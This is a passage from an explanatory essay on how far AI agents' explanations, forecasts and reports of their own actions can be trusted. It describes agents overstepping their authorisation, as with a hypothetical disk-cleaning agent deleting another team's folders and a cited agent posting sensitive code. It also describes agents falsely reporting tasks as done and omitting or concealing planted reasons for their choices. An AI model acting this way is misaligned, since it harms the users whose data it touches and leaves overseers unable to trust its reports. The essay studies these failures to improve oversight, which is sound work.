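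Even these four results don't show whether both causes contributed to the deletion in the original run. If the log shows that the agent deleted the folders before it looked up any labels, the note was the cause and the labels were only a backup. If the note and the labels were both in the prompt for the same model call, there may be no way to tell.

### False explanations in people

Psychologists studied plausible but false explanations long before language models existed. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people preferred the one on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason. When asked directly, nearly everyone denied that it had any effect.

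In another of their studies, 81 students memorised word pairs and then named examples of various things. Students who had learned "ocean–moon" were more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. Across eight such cues, the share of target answers doubled from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could recall the word pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mother used it.

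The students' reasons may have been partly true. An older experiment by the psychologist Norman Maier, which Nisbett and Wilson describe, produced plainly false explanations. People had to tie together two hanging cords that were too far apart to reach at the same time. Maier casually set one cord swinging, and typically within 45 seconds they tied a weight to a cord and used it as a pendulum. Even after persistent questioning, slightly less than a third credited the swinging cord with giving them the idea. Some people had earlier seen Maier twirl a weight on a cord, which he had found to be no help. They all credited the twirling and denied that the swinging cord had played any part.

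Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people often explain themselves by judging which causes look plausible. They tested this with a passage from a novel in which a drunk mother accidentally drowns her baby. Removing a description of the baby's messy crib made no detectable difference to the emotional impact students reported. Yet 86% of those who read the description said it increased the impact. Students who read the version without it predicted almost the same effect. An explanation based only on what seems plausible can still be true, but it is unsupported.

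Nisbett and Wilson chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, so their results don't show how often everyday explanations fail. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical reassessment of the stocking study, argues that sceptical readings misunderstand what introspection is about. Some shoppers may have accurately reported that a pair felt softer without knowing that its position had produced the feeling.

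Comparing groups also cannot show that a particular person's reason was false. Johansson, Hall and colleagues avoided this problem with a card trick in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005). They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. In three of each person's trials, the experimenter secretly handed over the rejected face and asked why the person had chosen it. People noticed the swap at the time in 46 of 354 trials, or 13%. The figure was at most 26% when it included people who mentioned the swap later.

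In the other trials, people explained a choice they had not made. Some cited features that only the rejected face had, which cannot have been the reason for the original choice. A few gave reasons that fitted only the face they had picked. Raters found explanations of these swapped choices just as confident, detailed and emotional as explanations of real choices. Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews afterwards ruled out that people had noticed the swap but were afraid to say so. *Magic at the Marketplace* (Hall, 2010) repeated the trick with jam and tea, and people detected no more than a third of the swaps.

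An agent could be in the same position after compaction. If a bad summary listed folders as deleted when the agent had kept them, and the engineer asked why it deleted them, the agent might well give a reason.

### Explanations that leave out a planted cause

Researchers can show that a language model's explanation misses the real cause only if they know what the cause was, and the simplest way to know is to plant one. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) took 2,116 multiple-choice questions and added a sentence to each saying that a domain expert had concluded that a particular wrong answer was correct. Each model answered every question with and without this cue. Without it, three of the models chose the wrong answer about 22% of the time. The cue raised that rate by 68.3 percentage points for Qwen3-1.7B, 63.8 for Llama-3.2-3B and 65.0 for Qwen3-8B. For a fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B,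 the increase was 29.7 points.

Eftekharizadeh then asked each model why it had chosen the wrong answer. The explanations credited the expert in 6.4% of cases for Qwen3-8B and in at most 1.8% for the other three models. Eftekharizadeh checked these counts by reading every apparent mention by hand and searching the remaining explanations for mentions phrased in other ways. Out of 8,464 explanations, this turned up eight that the first count had missed. A 48-token limit had cut off seven of the eight just before they named the expert.

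One weakness is that the models had to explain the wrong answer even when they had resisted the cue and chosen another, much like the people who received the wrong photograph. This did not create the main result, since the three larger models credited the expert in only 1.8%, 0.5% and 3.1% of the cases where they had followed the cue. Qwen3-8B mentioned the expert much more often after resisting the cue, in 16.7% of cases.

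### Looking for the cue inside the model

A model could use the cue when writing an explanation that never mentions the expert. The text would look the same whether or not it did, so Eftekharizadeh looked for the cue's influence in the models' activations.

Researchers commonly rely on three kinds of evidence for such an influence: a few parts of the network account for most of an effect, copying activations from one run into another changes the output, or the information in question can be read from the activations. Eftekharizadeh argues that each can occur even if the model doesn't use that information. For example, copying activations from the answering run into the explaining run moved the measured output by 0.194, and copying them from a run in which the cue named a different answer moved it by 0.189. Almost all of the effect therefore came from inserting activations from another run,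 regardless of which answer the cue named.

The main test used a direction in the model's activations that encodes which answer the cue named. Such directions were easy to find, and they reconstructed the cue's effect on the activations almost perfectly for new questions. Eftekharizadeh then erased the information along that direction:

h′ = h − ⟨h, v⟩v

Here h is the activation, v is the unit-length direction, and ⟨h, v⟩ is the amount of h that lies along v. If the explanation depends on this information, erasing it should move the probabilities for the explanation's next word towards what they would be under a different cue. The largest effect, in Llama-3.2-3B, was statistically clear but only about 0.28% of the shift caused by changing the cue.

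Almost any edit to a model's activations can have some effect, so Eftekharizadeh compared this one with two controls. One was a random direction with the same overall statistics as real activations, and the cue direction easily beat it. The other was a scrambled-label control. Eftekharizadeh shuffled the labels that recorded which answer each cue had named, then found a direction in the shuffled data by the same procedure. This direction carries no information about the real cue, but it has any bias that the procedure itself introduces. The share of the effect that it reproduces is

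R = |θ₀| / |θ|

where θ is the effect of the cue direction and θ₀ is the effect of the scrambled one. Eftekharizadeh had decided beforehand that the upper end of the confidence interval for R had to be below 0.5. Over three shuffles, R was between 0.61 and 0.76. Most of the effect therefore appeared even without the cue's identity, and a study that used only the random direction would have reported a positive result.

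Llama-3.2-1B did pass on one measure, in which Eftekharizadeh replaced the information along the cue direction instead of erasing it. But the edits along the cue direction were about three times as large as those along the scrambled direction and twelve times as large as those along the random one, and larger edits could have larger effects whatever they contain. Changing the cue also changes whether the expert agrees with the answer the model has to explain, and the experiment could not separate the effect of the cue from the effect of that agreement.

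It is therefore unresolved whether these explanations draw on the cue. A failed control removes one piece of evidence for a connection, but the connection could still exist. Eftekharizadeh edited only one position in the text along one direction, and the cue might act through several positions at once or in a more complicated form. The same caution applies to Guo and colleagues' finding that copied activations shifted a model's answers and explanations together, although their comparison of two differently trained models controls for some of the general effects. Even if a tool found that the disk-cleaning agent's activations represented the note while it wrote its report, that would not show that the report was based on the note.

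### Planting a reason in the model's own reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and each part of that text becomes input for the next. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) used this to plant a reason that the model would treat as its own. They asked for lists in which Einstein almost always appears, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, and inserted a decision to leave him out at the start of the model's reasoning. In the plausible version, the reason was that pseudoscientific groups had co-opted his name. In the extreme version, it was that Einstein was human and the model hated humans.

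Afterwards, the researchers asked the model why Einstein was missing and sorted its answers into three types. In a disclosed answer, the model gives the planted reason as its own. In a fabricated answer, it gives a specific but different reason, and in an evasive answer, it stays vague. The table shows average results for 50 such questions, each run 100 times. Without a planted reason, more than 99% of lists included the expected item.

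| Model | Item still listed, extreme reason | Disclosed, extreme reason | Item still listed, plausible reason | Disclosed, plausible reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26.4% | 5.1% | 43.6% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 8.1% | 17.9% | 7.1% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.8% | 1.0% | 13.9% | 14.2% |

The planted reasons changed most of the lists, but the models seldom disclosed the extreme reasons. They typically gave a respectable reason instead, such as wanting to cover a range of fields. Qwen3-235B disclosed most of the plausible reasons, so at least that model could often report a planted reason when it was presentable.

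The true disclosure rates are probably somewhat higher. Hao and colleagues counted an answer as disclosed only if it restated the planted reason and accepted it as the model's own. They also report 30,000 follow-up answers, the same as the number of runs with a planted reason, so the rates seem to include runs in which the item was still on the list and there was no omission to explain. Including those runs would affect DeepSeek-R1's rate most.

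Where a reason appears can also affect whether the model discloses it. In a small case study, Hao and colleagues planted an extreme reason for leaving Abraham Lincoln off a list of presidents. When they put it in the user's message, DeepSeek-R1 said that the user had asked for Lincoln's omission. When they put it in the system prompt or in the model's reasoning, the model gave a false historical justification. However, the system prompt also told the model that its reasoning was private, which may have discouraged disclosure. The results suggest that whether the disk-cleaning agent mentions the note could depend on where in the prompt the scaffold puts the note.

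Hao and colleagues describe the models as concealing the planted reason. They found that Qwen3-8B's activations during its explanations correlated with those associated with flattery (up to 0.56) and, less strongly, with those associated with dishonesty. These correlations are the highest among 50 items in one model, and without controls like Eftekharizadeh's, they are weak evidence that the model was concealing anything.

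### Whether written reasoning leads to the answer

Planted reasoning may work well on lists of great scientists because no single answer is correct. It could have less effect when the model already knows the answer. In *Project Ariadne*, Khanzadeh (2026) reversed the first step in the written reasoning of an agent based on GPT-4o, let the agent continue, and compared its final answer with the original. The answer stayed essentially the same for 92% of general-knowledge questions and 96% of science questions, but for only 20% of mathematics questions. In one case, the agent had to start from the premise that people do not cause global warming and still reached nearly the same answer as before.

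Khanzadeh concludes that on factual questions the reasoning is "theater" and that the model's stored knowledge determines the answer. The test does not establish this. Later steps often corrected the contradiction, and the corrected reasoning may have led to the answer. The written reasoning and the stored knowledge could also each have been enough to produce the same answer. The numbers are doubtful too. Khanzadeh describes 500 questions but reports an audit of 30 traces, and rates of 92% and 96% in two separate subjects would require at least 35 traces.

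Reading a model's reasoning closely is not much help in telling which steps affected later ones. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) took models' reasoning on simple school mathematics problems, removed one sentence at a time, and had the model rewrite a later sentence. They then showed people four of the earlier sentences and asked which one, if removed, would change the later one. Eighty people answered 50 of these questions and were right 29% of the time, when guessing would give 25%. Nobody scored above 48%. On the 25 questions where at least half of them agreed, the most popular answer was right only 40% of the time.

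Some of this difficulty comes from what the test counts as a cause. In one problem, about a man who runs 60-metre sprints, the model wrote that each sprint is 60 metres. An earlier sentence had already given that length, but the test's correct answer was a different sentence, the model's own instruction to go step by step. Removing that instruction changed what the model wrote next. Removing the sentence with the length did not, presumably because the model could still get the length from the problem. The study is good evidence that people cannot tell by reading which sentence made a difference, but weaker evidence that they misunderstand the argument.

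### Omission and falsehood

Most of these experiments with language models found omissions, and defenders of self-explanation can fairly say that an omission is not a falsehood. Eftekharizadeh counted mentions of the expert but did not test the reasons the models gave instead. In Hao and colleagues' experiment, the models kept reasoning after the planted line. A model might then have decided to cover a range of fields as a way to exclude Einstein, which would make its explanation incomplete but not false. To test this, researchers would have to keep the planted line, stop the model from adopting that criterion, and see whether Einstein reappeared.

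Both people and language models can give causally false explanations. Showing this requires testing the cause an explanation names. Maier ran such a test on people with the twirling weight, and Zeng and colleagues ran one on a language model with the jigsaw problem, where Opus 4.7 credited an instruction that had made no difference. In the larger experiments, the common failure was instead leaving out a decisive cause.

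The difference may be small for someone who has to fix the problem. If the disk-cleaning agent truthfully says that the folders were old but omits the note, the engineer may tighten the age limit and leave the note in memory. The possibility that a model uses a cause without mentioning it might matter to a researcher who can study the model's activations, but it doesn't help team B, which has only the report.

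### False explanations can change later behaviour

An explanation can be wrong about the past and still affect what happens next. Nisbett and Wilson describe a 1967 experiment by Valins and Ray in which people who feared snakes heard fake heartbeats that they believed were their own. The heartbeats sped up when they saw a warning of an electric shock, but not when they saw pictures of snakes. Afterwards, these people went closer to a live boa constrictor than people who knew that the sounds were not their heartbeat, though they didn't report being any less afraid.

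The disk-cleaning agent's report could have a similar effect if the scaffold saved it to memory. On the next job, the agent might treat the age of another team's files as reason enough to delete them. Hao and colleagues found that a single planted line changed most of the lists, so this is a realistic worry.

The same influence could be useful. After reading that it deletes only team A's folders, an agent may be more likely to limit itself to those folders, even if the statement is false about its last job. But the statement then serves as an instruction. If the scaffold stores it as history, anyone who later investigates the lost folders will start from a false premise.

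### Explanations written for the user

Engineers who built expert systems had a more basic objection to demanding causal accuracy. In *Reconstructive expert system explanation*, Wick and Thompson (1992) argued that existing explanations were little more than traces of detailed problem-solving steps, and so suited the engineers who maintained these systems far better than the people who used them. They proposed a separate process to reconstruct an explanation for the user. This explanation need not follow the steps the system took to reach its answer, just as a mathematician can publish a proof without the false starts that led to it.

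This is a good defence when the user wants to know whether a result is sound. If a program recommends a lower dose of a heart drug, a doctor needs a medical justification they can check, and the order in which the program applied its rules doesn't matter. Likewise, the engineer could use the agent's report to check that team A's folders were old enough to delete. But team B is asking about something that happened. A justification the agent worked out afterwards can't answer that, even if it is sound, and it would mislead them if they took it for the cause.

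### How much the agent's answer should count

None of these experiments measured how often agents give causally false explanations of long runs. The high omission rates are for causes that researchers planted, sometimes choosing them for their strong effects. Eftekharizadeh, for example, chose the expert's opinion because it changed more answers in a pilot than the other cues did. The models that explained these planted causes were all open, and several were small. Training can also make explanations more accurate on some narrow tasks.

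Nisbett and Wilson expect people's explanations to be accurate when the real cause is both noticeable and plausible, and inaccurate otherwise. This suggests being most careful when the real cause may be hard to notice or seem implausible. A misread label is neither noticeable nor plausible, unlike the note about team B's folders, so the agent would probably not name the label even if it were the cause.

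The agent's answer may therefore be weak evidence even when it is right. Karvonen and colleagues' smaller model named users' opinions as a cause in 84% of cases where they had mattered and 82% of cases where they had not. Suppose the disk-cleaning agent blamed notes at the same rates. If the engineer initially thought there was a 50% chance that the note was the cause, the agent's answer blaming it would raise that probability to 84 / (84 + 82), or about 51%.

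## Recording expectations and outcomes

Suppose the engineer asks the disk-cleaning agent after the job how much space it had expected to free. A new model call writes the answer from a prompt that already contains the result. The agent might answer 45 GB or "about 30 GB", and the second would look like an excellent forecast because it is close to the result. The engineer can tell which answer is true only if the scaffold stored the forecast before the first deletion.

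### Why the forecast has to come first

An agent learns from a forecast by comparing it with what happened. Here the error is 14 GB, which suggests a lower forecast next time. The comparison helps only if the forecast could have turned out wrong. Once the actual figure of 31 GB is in the prompt, the model could plausibly write a forecast close to it, even without any intent to mislead. The apparent error could then be small however badly the agent had planned.

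The agent should forecast a result that somebody can later check, because a vague forecast can fit any result. "This should free plenty of space" fits 31 GB as well as 45 GB. The agent's actual forecast, 90% confidence in 45 GB, is also unclear. It could mean exactly 45 GB, which would almost never happen, or at least the 40 GB that the engineer asked for.

Seeing finished work can change a forecast even before anyone knows the result. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had agents estimate the chance of success on 100 programming tasks before, during and after an attempt by another agent that used the same model. One task was to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. Before the attempt, the estimate was 45%, because the fix depended on the exact name of a setting in other software. After the attempt, an agent that read the new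 code thought its logic seemed sound and estimated 82%, but the code failed.

For all three models in the study, the estimates made beforehand separated successes from failures slightly better than those made afterwards. The differences were small enough to be due to chance, but they give no reason to replace an early forecast with a later one, so the scaffold should keep both.

### Forward models and efference copies

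A forward model predicts what will happen if an agent takes a certain action in its current state:

ŝₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ)

Here s is the state, a is the action and ŝ is the predicted next state. Engineers use forward models to control robots, and many neuroscientists think brains use them to control movement.

When the brain sends a command to the muscles, it also sends its sensory systems a copy of the command or a prediction of what the movement will feel like. *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI* (Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues, 2026) explains that the brain uses this signal, called an efference copy, to dampen the sensations its own movement should produce, so the sensations that remain are more likely to come from the outside world. Disruptions to this process may contribute to disorders in which people don't recognise that they caused something, or believe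 they caused something they didn't.

The disk-cleaning agent also has to separate its own effects from other changes to the disk. If another job wrote 14 GB of new files during the cleaning, the agent's deletions freed 45 GB, as it forecast. If nothing else changed, the agent overestimated how much its deletions would free. The free-space readings before and after the cleaning are the same in both cases, so the engineer also needs the sizes of the deleted folders and a record of what other jobs wrote.

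An efference copy is useful partly because it leaves with the command and arrives before the resulting sensations. A scaffold can do the same by storing each important tool call and its predicted effect before running the call.

### Systems that diagnose their own surprises

AI researchers built systems around failed expectations long before language models could act as agents. In *The metacognitive loop I*, Anderson, Oates and colleagues (2006) argue that a system should have expectations for every action it takes, and general expectations about how things go when it is working properly. They describe a robot in a driving contest that ran into a fence it could not see and kept trying to move forward until people shut it down to save its motors. If the robot had expected to make progress, it could have noticed something was wrong without detecting the fence.

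*Toward an Integrated Metacognitive Architecture* (Cox, Oates and Perlis, 2011) describes a version of the metacognitive loop that attaches to another system, such as a robot. The robot supplies its sensor readings and its expectations, for example that it will reach a certain place within ten seconds. The loop notes a mismatch between the two, assesses it, and guides a response. It connects each kind of mismatch to failures that could have caused it, and each failure to possible responses, such as trying again, recalibrating a sensor or asking for help. It then estimates how likely each failure is and chooses the response with the highest expected net benefit.

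Meta-AQUA, a program that reads stories and explains why the characters act as they do, examines the causes of its failures more closely. When one of its explanations fails, it passes a trace of its reasoning to a learning component, which looks for a stored pattern that matches the trace, uses that pattern to identify the faulty knowledge, and sets a goal to repair it. Cox and colleagues give the example of calling a new acquaintance Bill when his name is John. The mismatch is between the two names, but the cause might be poor indexing in memory, so the goal would be to index the correct name so that it comes to mind next time.

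Meta-AQUA's theory distinguishes three signs of failure. In a contradiction, the result differs from the expectation. In an impasse, the system tried to form an expectation but could not. In a surprise, it never tried to form one. An agent's record should also distinguish these cases, because a blank forecast could mean that the agent found the job unpredictable or that it did not think about the result.

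In goal-driven autonomy, a related approach, an agent uses its explanation of a failed expectation to decide whether to change its goal. If a simple disk-cleaning agent freed only 31 GB, it might look for more folders to delete until it reached 40 GB. An agent using goal-driven autonomy could instead change its goal to finding out what was filling the disk, or to asking the engineer whether 31 GB was enough.

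Checking expectations could also have helped while the disk job was running. The agent forecast 20 deletions, so the 21st was a mismatch and a reason to stop. Stopping before it would have saved all three of team B's folders if they were the last to be deleted, but if they were the first, only a forecast that listed the folders by path would have saved them.

Too much checking has its own cost. Anderson and colleagues point out that their loop improves performance only when

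D × V > F × I

where D is the number of real problems it detects, V is the average value of responding to one, F is the number of false alarms and I is the average cost of each. In their experiments with programs that learn from rewards, the loop helped most after large changes in the environment, and drastic responses to small changes could make performance worse. An agent that stopped to investigate every 1 GB error would be of little use for unattended work.

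A system can check its expectations without having a self-model. Cox and colleagues say that neither the loop nor Meta-AQUA has an explicit model of itself, so neither can answer questions such as which tasks it is good at. To answer them, a system has to keep the results of its checks and generalise from them.

### Agents that work out what they did

Some simulated agents do well without any record of their own actions. *Active inference for action-unaware agents* (2025) compares two kinds of agent learning to navigate small grids. One kind had access to its past moves, while the other had no efference copy (an internal copy of its action commands). The second kind had to infer which sequence of moves best explained its observations, and then plan how to continue.

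In a grid of nine squares, ten agents knew their moves and ten had no record of them and had to infer them. Episode 37 was the first in which all ten agents that knew their moves reached the goal, and episode 38 was the first in which all ten of the others did. Success rates later dipped in both groups, more deeply for the agents without a record, but both recovered. The two groups also had similar results in a simple maze.

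This shows that an agent can sometimes reconstruct its actions from their results. It was easy here because each agent could see exactly where it was, each move always had the same effect, and in the nine-square grid there were at most 256 sequences of moves to consider. It would be much harder on a server, where many combinations of folders could add up to 31 GB and other jobs also change the disk.

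Even the agents without a record of their actions predicted where each sequence of moves would lead and compared the predictions with what they saw. The experiment is therefore evidence that agents don't always need an action log to perform well, but it has little bearing on whether to store predictions. It also doesn't help team B, which needs to know exactly which folders the agent deleted.

### Reports that drift towards the plan

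An agent's account of what happened can also change to fit its forecast, so that it reports the result it had planned for even though it did something else along the way. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich looked for this pattern in 5,851 real coding sessions containing 355,942 tool calls. They sorted each planned, executed and reported action into one of six types, such as reading, writing and executing, and compared the sequences.

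Divergence measures how far the agent departed from its plan:

Div = 1 − LCS(P, L) / |P|

P is the planned sequence, L is the logged sequence, and |P| is the number of planned steps. LCS is the length of the longest series of steps that appears in both in the same order, even if other steps come in between. Omission is the share of logged actions that nothing in the report refers to. Repair measures whether the report R resembles the plan more than it resembles the log:

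Rep = LCS(R, P) / |R| − LCS(R, L) / |R|

Suppose the disk-cleaning agent plans a small job in which it will list the folders, delete the old ones with one command and write a list of what it deleted. It actually lists the folders, reads their ownership labels and deletes the old ones, but never writes the list. It then reports that it deleted the folders and wrote the list.

- Two of the three planned steps appear in the log, so divergence is 1/3.
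- The report mentions one of the three logged actions, so omission is 2/3.
- Both reported steps are in the plan but only one is in the log, so repair is 1 − 1/2 = 1/2.

Reports in the real sessions mentioned 9% of actions, an average omission of 0.906. When Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich gave a language model only the report and asked it to reconstruct the types of action in the log, it recovered about a fifth of them. Reports were only slightly less complete in sessions where a developer later had to change the agent's code, so a sparse report is normal and gives little warning of problems.

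On average, agents did not carry out about 28% of their planned steps. Developers were no more likely to correct the code afterwards when this divergence was high, so it was not a sign of bad work. The median repair score was zero, meaning that reports did not generally resemble the plan more than the log. But the further an agent departed from its plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan instead of the log (the correlation between divergence and repair was 0.548).

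Some of that correlation follows from the definitions. When divergence is zero, the log contains every planned step in order, so any sequence the report shares with the plan is also in the log, and repair cannot be above zero. As divergence increases, positive scores become possible. Controlling for the lengths of the plans, logs and reports barely changed the result, but it does not remove this effect. Swapping reports between sessions and repeating the analysis would show how much of the correlation remains.

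The drift also doesn't show that the reports were false, because the measure compares only types of action, not which file the agent changed or whether the change worked. A report can list the steps in their planned order and still describe the result correctly.

### Why the study can't say how often reports are false

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich tried to count unsupported claims. They used simple rules to match claims to the log when the claims named a particular file or command, and a language model to classify most of the rest. This method labelled 35.3% of claims as unsupported.

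To check the model, the researchers judged 99 of the claims it had judged, without seeing its verdicts. The model had labeled 67% of them as supported, but the researchers labeled only 36% as supported. The labels matched on 56% of the claims, when about 45% would match by chance at those rates. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.185.

The 35.3% figure therefore depends heavily on a judge that often credited agents with work that wasn't in the log. The hand-checked figure can't replace it, because the researchers sampled only claims that the rules had failed to match, and chose them to cover the model's different verdicts rather than to represent all claims. An unsupported claim may also be true. For example, if an agent reports that all tests pass without having run them, the tests may still pass. The 35.3% figure therefore can't be used as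 a rate of false reports, and Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich draw no conclusion from it.

The failed check is less of a problem for the omission figure. A judge that is too generous to the agent will count too many logged actions as reported, so the true share of omitted actions is, if anything, probably higher than the figure.

### Three ways to say that a job is done

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week test in which twenty researchers tried to make AI agents fail. The agents had email accounts, chat, file storage and a command line. The paper compares some agents' claims with the state of the systems those agents had acted on.

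One researcher asked an agent to delete an email that contained a secret. The agent had no tool for deleting emails. With the researcher's approval, it reset its local email setup and then claimed the secret was gone. Its owner found the message still in the mailbox on the email provider's website. The owner also had to reinstall the email software.

Three of the cases compare as follows:

| Request | What the tools did | What the agent claimed | What was true |
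|---|---|---|---|
| Delete an email | Reset the local email setup | The secret had been deleted | The email was still in the provider's mailbox |
| Keep checking a file | Started two background scripts | Setup was complete | Both scripts would run forever unless someone stopped them |
| Erase a researcher's details | Removed them from memory files | The record was gone | The current session still contained the conversation |

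The second claim was arguably true but left out something the owner needed to know. The other two were false. Shapira and colleagues looked for examples of failure and did not measure how often failures occur, so these cases show only that such reports happen in realistic use.

A record needs to store the tool's return message, the agent's claimed result and the checked state of the world separately. A tool's return message describes the operation the tool performed. The agent has to infer from it whether the user's request is complete, and that inference can be wrong even when every tool works correctly. On a Linux server, for example, a command can delete a large file without freeing any space, because the system keeps the data until every program that has the file open closes it. An agent cleaning a disk could receive 23 success messages and report that it had finished, although the disk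 was nearly as full as before.

The location of the check also matters. The agent had just wiped its local mailbox, so a search there would probably have found nothing and seemed to confirm that the email was gone. The owner found the email in the provider's copy of the mailbox, where the secret was still exposed.

False claims, like false explanations, can spread into later records. For example, the day after the email incident, the agent wrote in a public post that "nuclear options work".

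Shapira and colleagues attribute some of these failures to the agents' lack of a self-model, without which an agent can't recognise when a task is beyond it. A self-model might have stopped the agent from attempting the reset, but catching its false report afterwards required only a clear test of success and someone to run it.

### Whether 90% means 90%

A forecaster is well calibrated if, over many jobs, outcomes it calls 90% likely happen about 90% of the time, so a single failure doesn't show that a 90% forecast was wrong. Checking calibration requires a record of every forecast and its result, including those for jobs that went badly.

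The Brier score is a common way to grade forecasts:

B = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here p is the forecast probability, y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and n is the number of jobs. Lower scores are better. Suppose the disk-cleaning agent gives itself a 90% chance of success on each of ten jobs and succeeds on six. Each success adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and each failure adds (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81, so the score is

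(6 × 0.01 + 4 × 0.81) / 10 = 0.33

If the agent had said 60% every time, each success would have added 0.16 and each failure 0.36, for a score of 0.24. The 60% forecasts are better calibrated, but they still don't help the engineer decide which jobs to supervise. An agent that gave 80% to the six successes and 30% to the four failures would have scored 0.06.

Ten jobs are enough to cast doubt on the 90% figure but not to replace it with a precise one. If the agent had a 90% chance each time, it would succeed on six or fewer of ten jobs only about 1% of the time. But six successes in ten are compatible with a true rate from about 26% to 88%.

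When Kaddour and colleagues had agents review finished code, the agents' estimates were on average 34 to 55 percentage points too high, compared with 30 points in this example. The table's last column gives the score for always stating the model's actual success rate, which nobody would know in advance.

| Model | Actual success | Average estimate | Brier score | Brier score when told to find bugs | Always stating the actual rate |
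|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.17 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.20 |

Telling the reviewer to look for bugs improved all three models' scores, but every score was still worse than the constant forecast. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the bug-finding prompt lowered estimates about equally for code that worked and code that failed. Statistically correcting the ordinary estimates calibrated them far better than the prompt did. Anyone who has stored enough past forecasts with their results can make such a correction without changing the agent.

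Falling confidence during a run was not a reliable warning of failure either. Opus 4.5's estimates dropped as work progressed on 97% of tasks, by about as much when it succeeded as when it failed. These models are no longer the strongest available, and all the tasks involved programming, so the errors may be larger or smaller for current agents or other kinds of work.

Training can improve calibration directly. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, had a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, state its confidence at every step of simulated household tasks that it could attempt many times. Part of the training reward for each step was

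r = 1 − (c − Y)²

where c is the stated confidence and Y is 1 if the whole attempt eventually succeeds and 0 if it fails. If the true chance of success is p, the expected reward is highest when c equals p, so the model gains nothing by overstating or understating its confidence. After training, the average gap between confidence and actual success fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, and the agent completed as many tasks as before.

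The agent mostly learned which tasks were hard. It could often predict from the first step that it would fail a task, but it was much worse at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. This kind of training might teach the disk-cleaning agent that shared servers are risky, but it would be less likely to help the agent recognize that a note in memory had made today's job go wrong.

The forecast can come from the model's internal activations instead of the agent's own statements. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla, 2026) used activations to predict success as a model worked on command-line, database and Python tasks. These methods consistently did better than methods based on the text the model produced. A scaffold could store such a prediction next to the agent's own and later compare their accuracy.

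### What to record and who should fill it in

The agent or a separate predictor has to produce the forecast before the log can record it. The scaffold should then timestamp the forecast and prevent later changes. The agent should not set the test of success on its own, since it could make itself look well calibrated by forecasting something easy, such as that it will free at least 1 GB. It should not enter the checked result either. Similarly, SARSI has services outside the model write verified values.

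| Field | Disk-cleaning example | Who fills it in |
|---|---|---|
| Test of success | The agent's deletions free at least 40 GB | The engineer, before the job |
| Expected actions | 20 deletions, with folder paths | The agent, before the first deletion |
| Expected result | 45 GB freed, with a 90% chance of passing the test | The agent or a separate predictor, before the first deletion |
| Reason for any missing forecast | Tried and could not estimate, or did not try | The agent for the first, the scaffold for the second |
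| Tool returns | 23 messages that a deletion succeeded | The scaffold, as each call returns |
| Claimed result | The folders are gone | The agent, in its closing report |
| Checked state | 31 GB freed, with the time and method of measurement | Code that the agent cannot change |
| Error | 14 GB less than forecast, and three extra deletions | Ordinary code that compares the fields above |
| Suspected cause | The note in memory, not yet tested | The agent or the engineer, with the result of any rerun |

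Filling in every field for every tool call would take a lot of work, and listing a folder's contents rarely needs a forecast. Deletions, payments and messages to other people should have one because they are hard to undo. When nobody has checked a result, the field should read "not checked", so that neither the engineer nor the agent, when making its next forecast, mistakes a blank for a success.

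## Recording what the agent was authorised to do

The disk-cleaning agent forecast 20 deletions and made 23, so comparing the two numbers would reveal the three extra ones. Suppose instead that the agent had read the note about team B's folders before forecasting, listed all 23 folders by path, deleted exactly those and freed as much space as it predicted. Every tool call would have succeeded and every forecast would have matched the checked result, but the agent would still have deleted three folders without the engineer's permission.

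### Permission, scope and belief

The agent's technical permission covered every folder on the server, but its delegated scope covered only team A's old build folders. The agent's own belief about what it was allowed to do may have matched neither.

| | Team A's 20 folders | Team B's three folders |
|---|---|---|
| Could the agent delete them? | Yes | Yes |
| Had the engineer allowed it? | Yes | No |
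| Did the agent believe it was allowed? | Probably | Unknown |

The right fix depends on what the agent believed. If the agent thought the note extended its scope, the engineer should change how the agent treats notes. If it misread the ownership labels, it understood its scope but was wrong about which folders fell within it. If it knew the folders were off limits and deleted them anyway, clearer notes and labels won't help, and someone has to restrict what the agent can do.

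Before the first deletion, the scaffold could record this belief by having the agent list the folders it thinks it may delete and who gave it permission. Like any self-report, the list could be wrong, but ordinary code could compare it with the engineer's instruction while the folders still exist.

### Scope given in ordinary language

Conventional access control gives each account an exact set of permitted operations, but people usually tell agents what to do in sentences, which leave more room for interpretation. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete. The agent makes its suggestions, but it also archives several threads and deletes some promotions. The user loses nothing important, so checking only for harm would miss that the agent did more than the user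 asked.

To measure how often agents overstep, Zhang and colleagues collected 44 documented cases in which agents had gone beyond their instructions, and developed them into 286 tasks. They wrote an "authorization contract" for each task:

A = (I, C, O)

I denotes the user's instruction, C the set of criteria for completing the task, and O the set of actions outside the authorisation. Completion and overstepping were judged separately. In one task, the agent may diagnose a programming error and consult a forum, but may not post from the user's account. One agent posted sensitive code in a reply and then reported the correct fix, so it completed the task but also overstepped.

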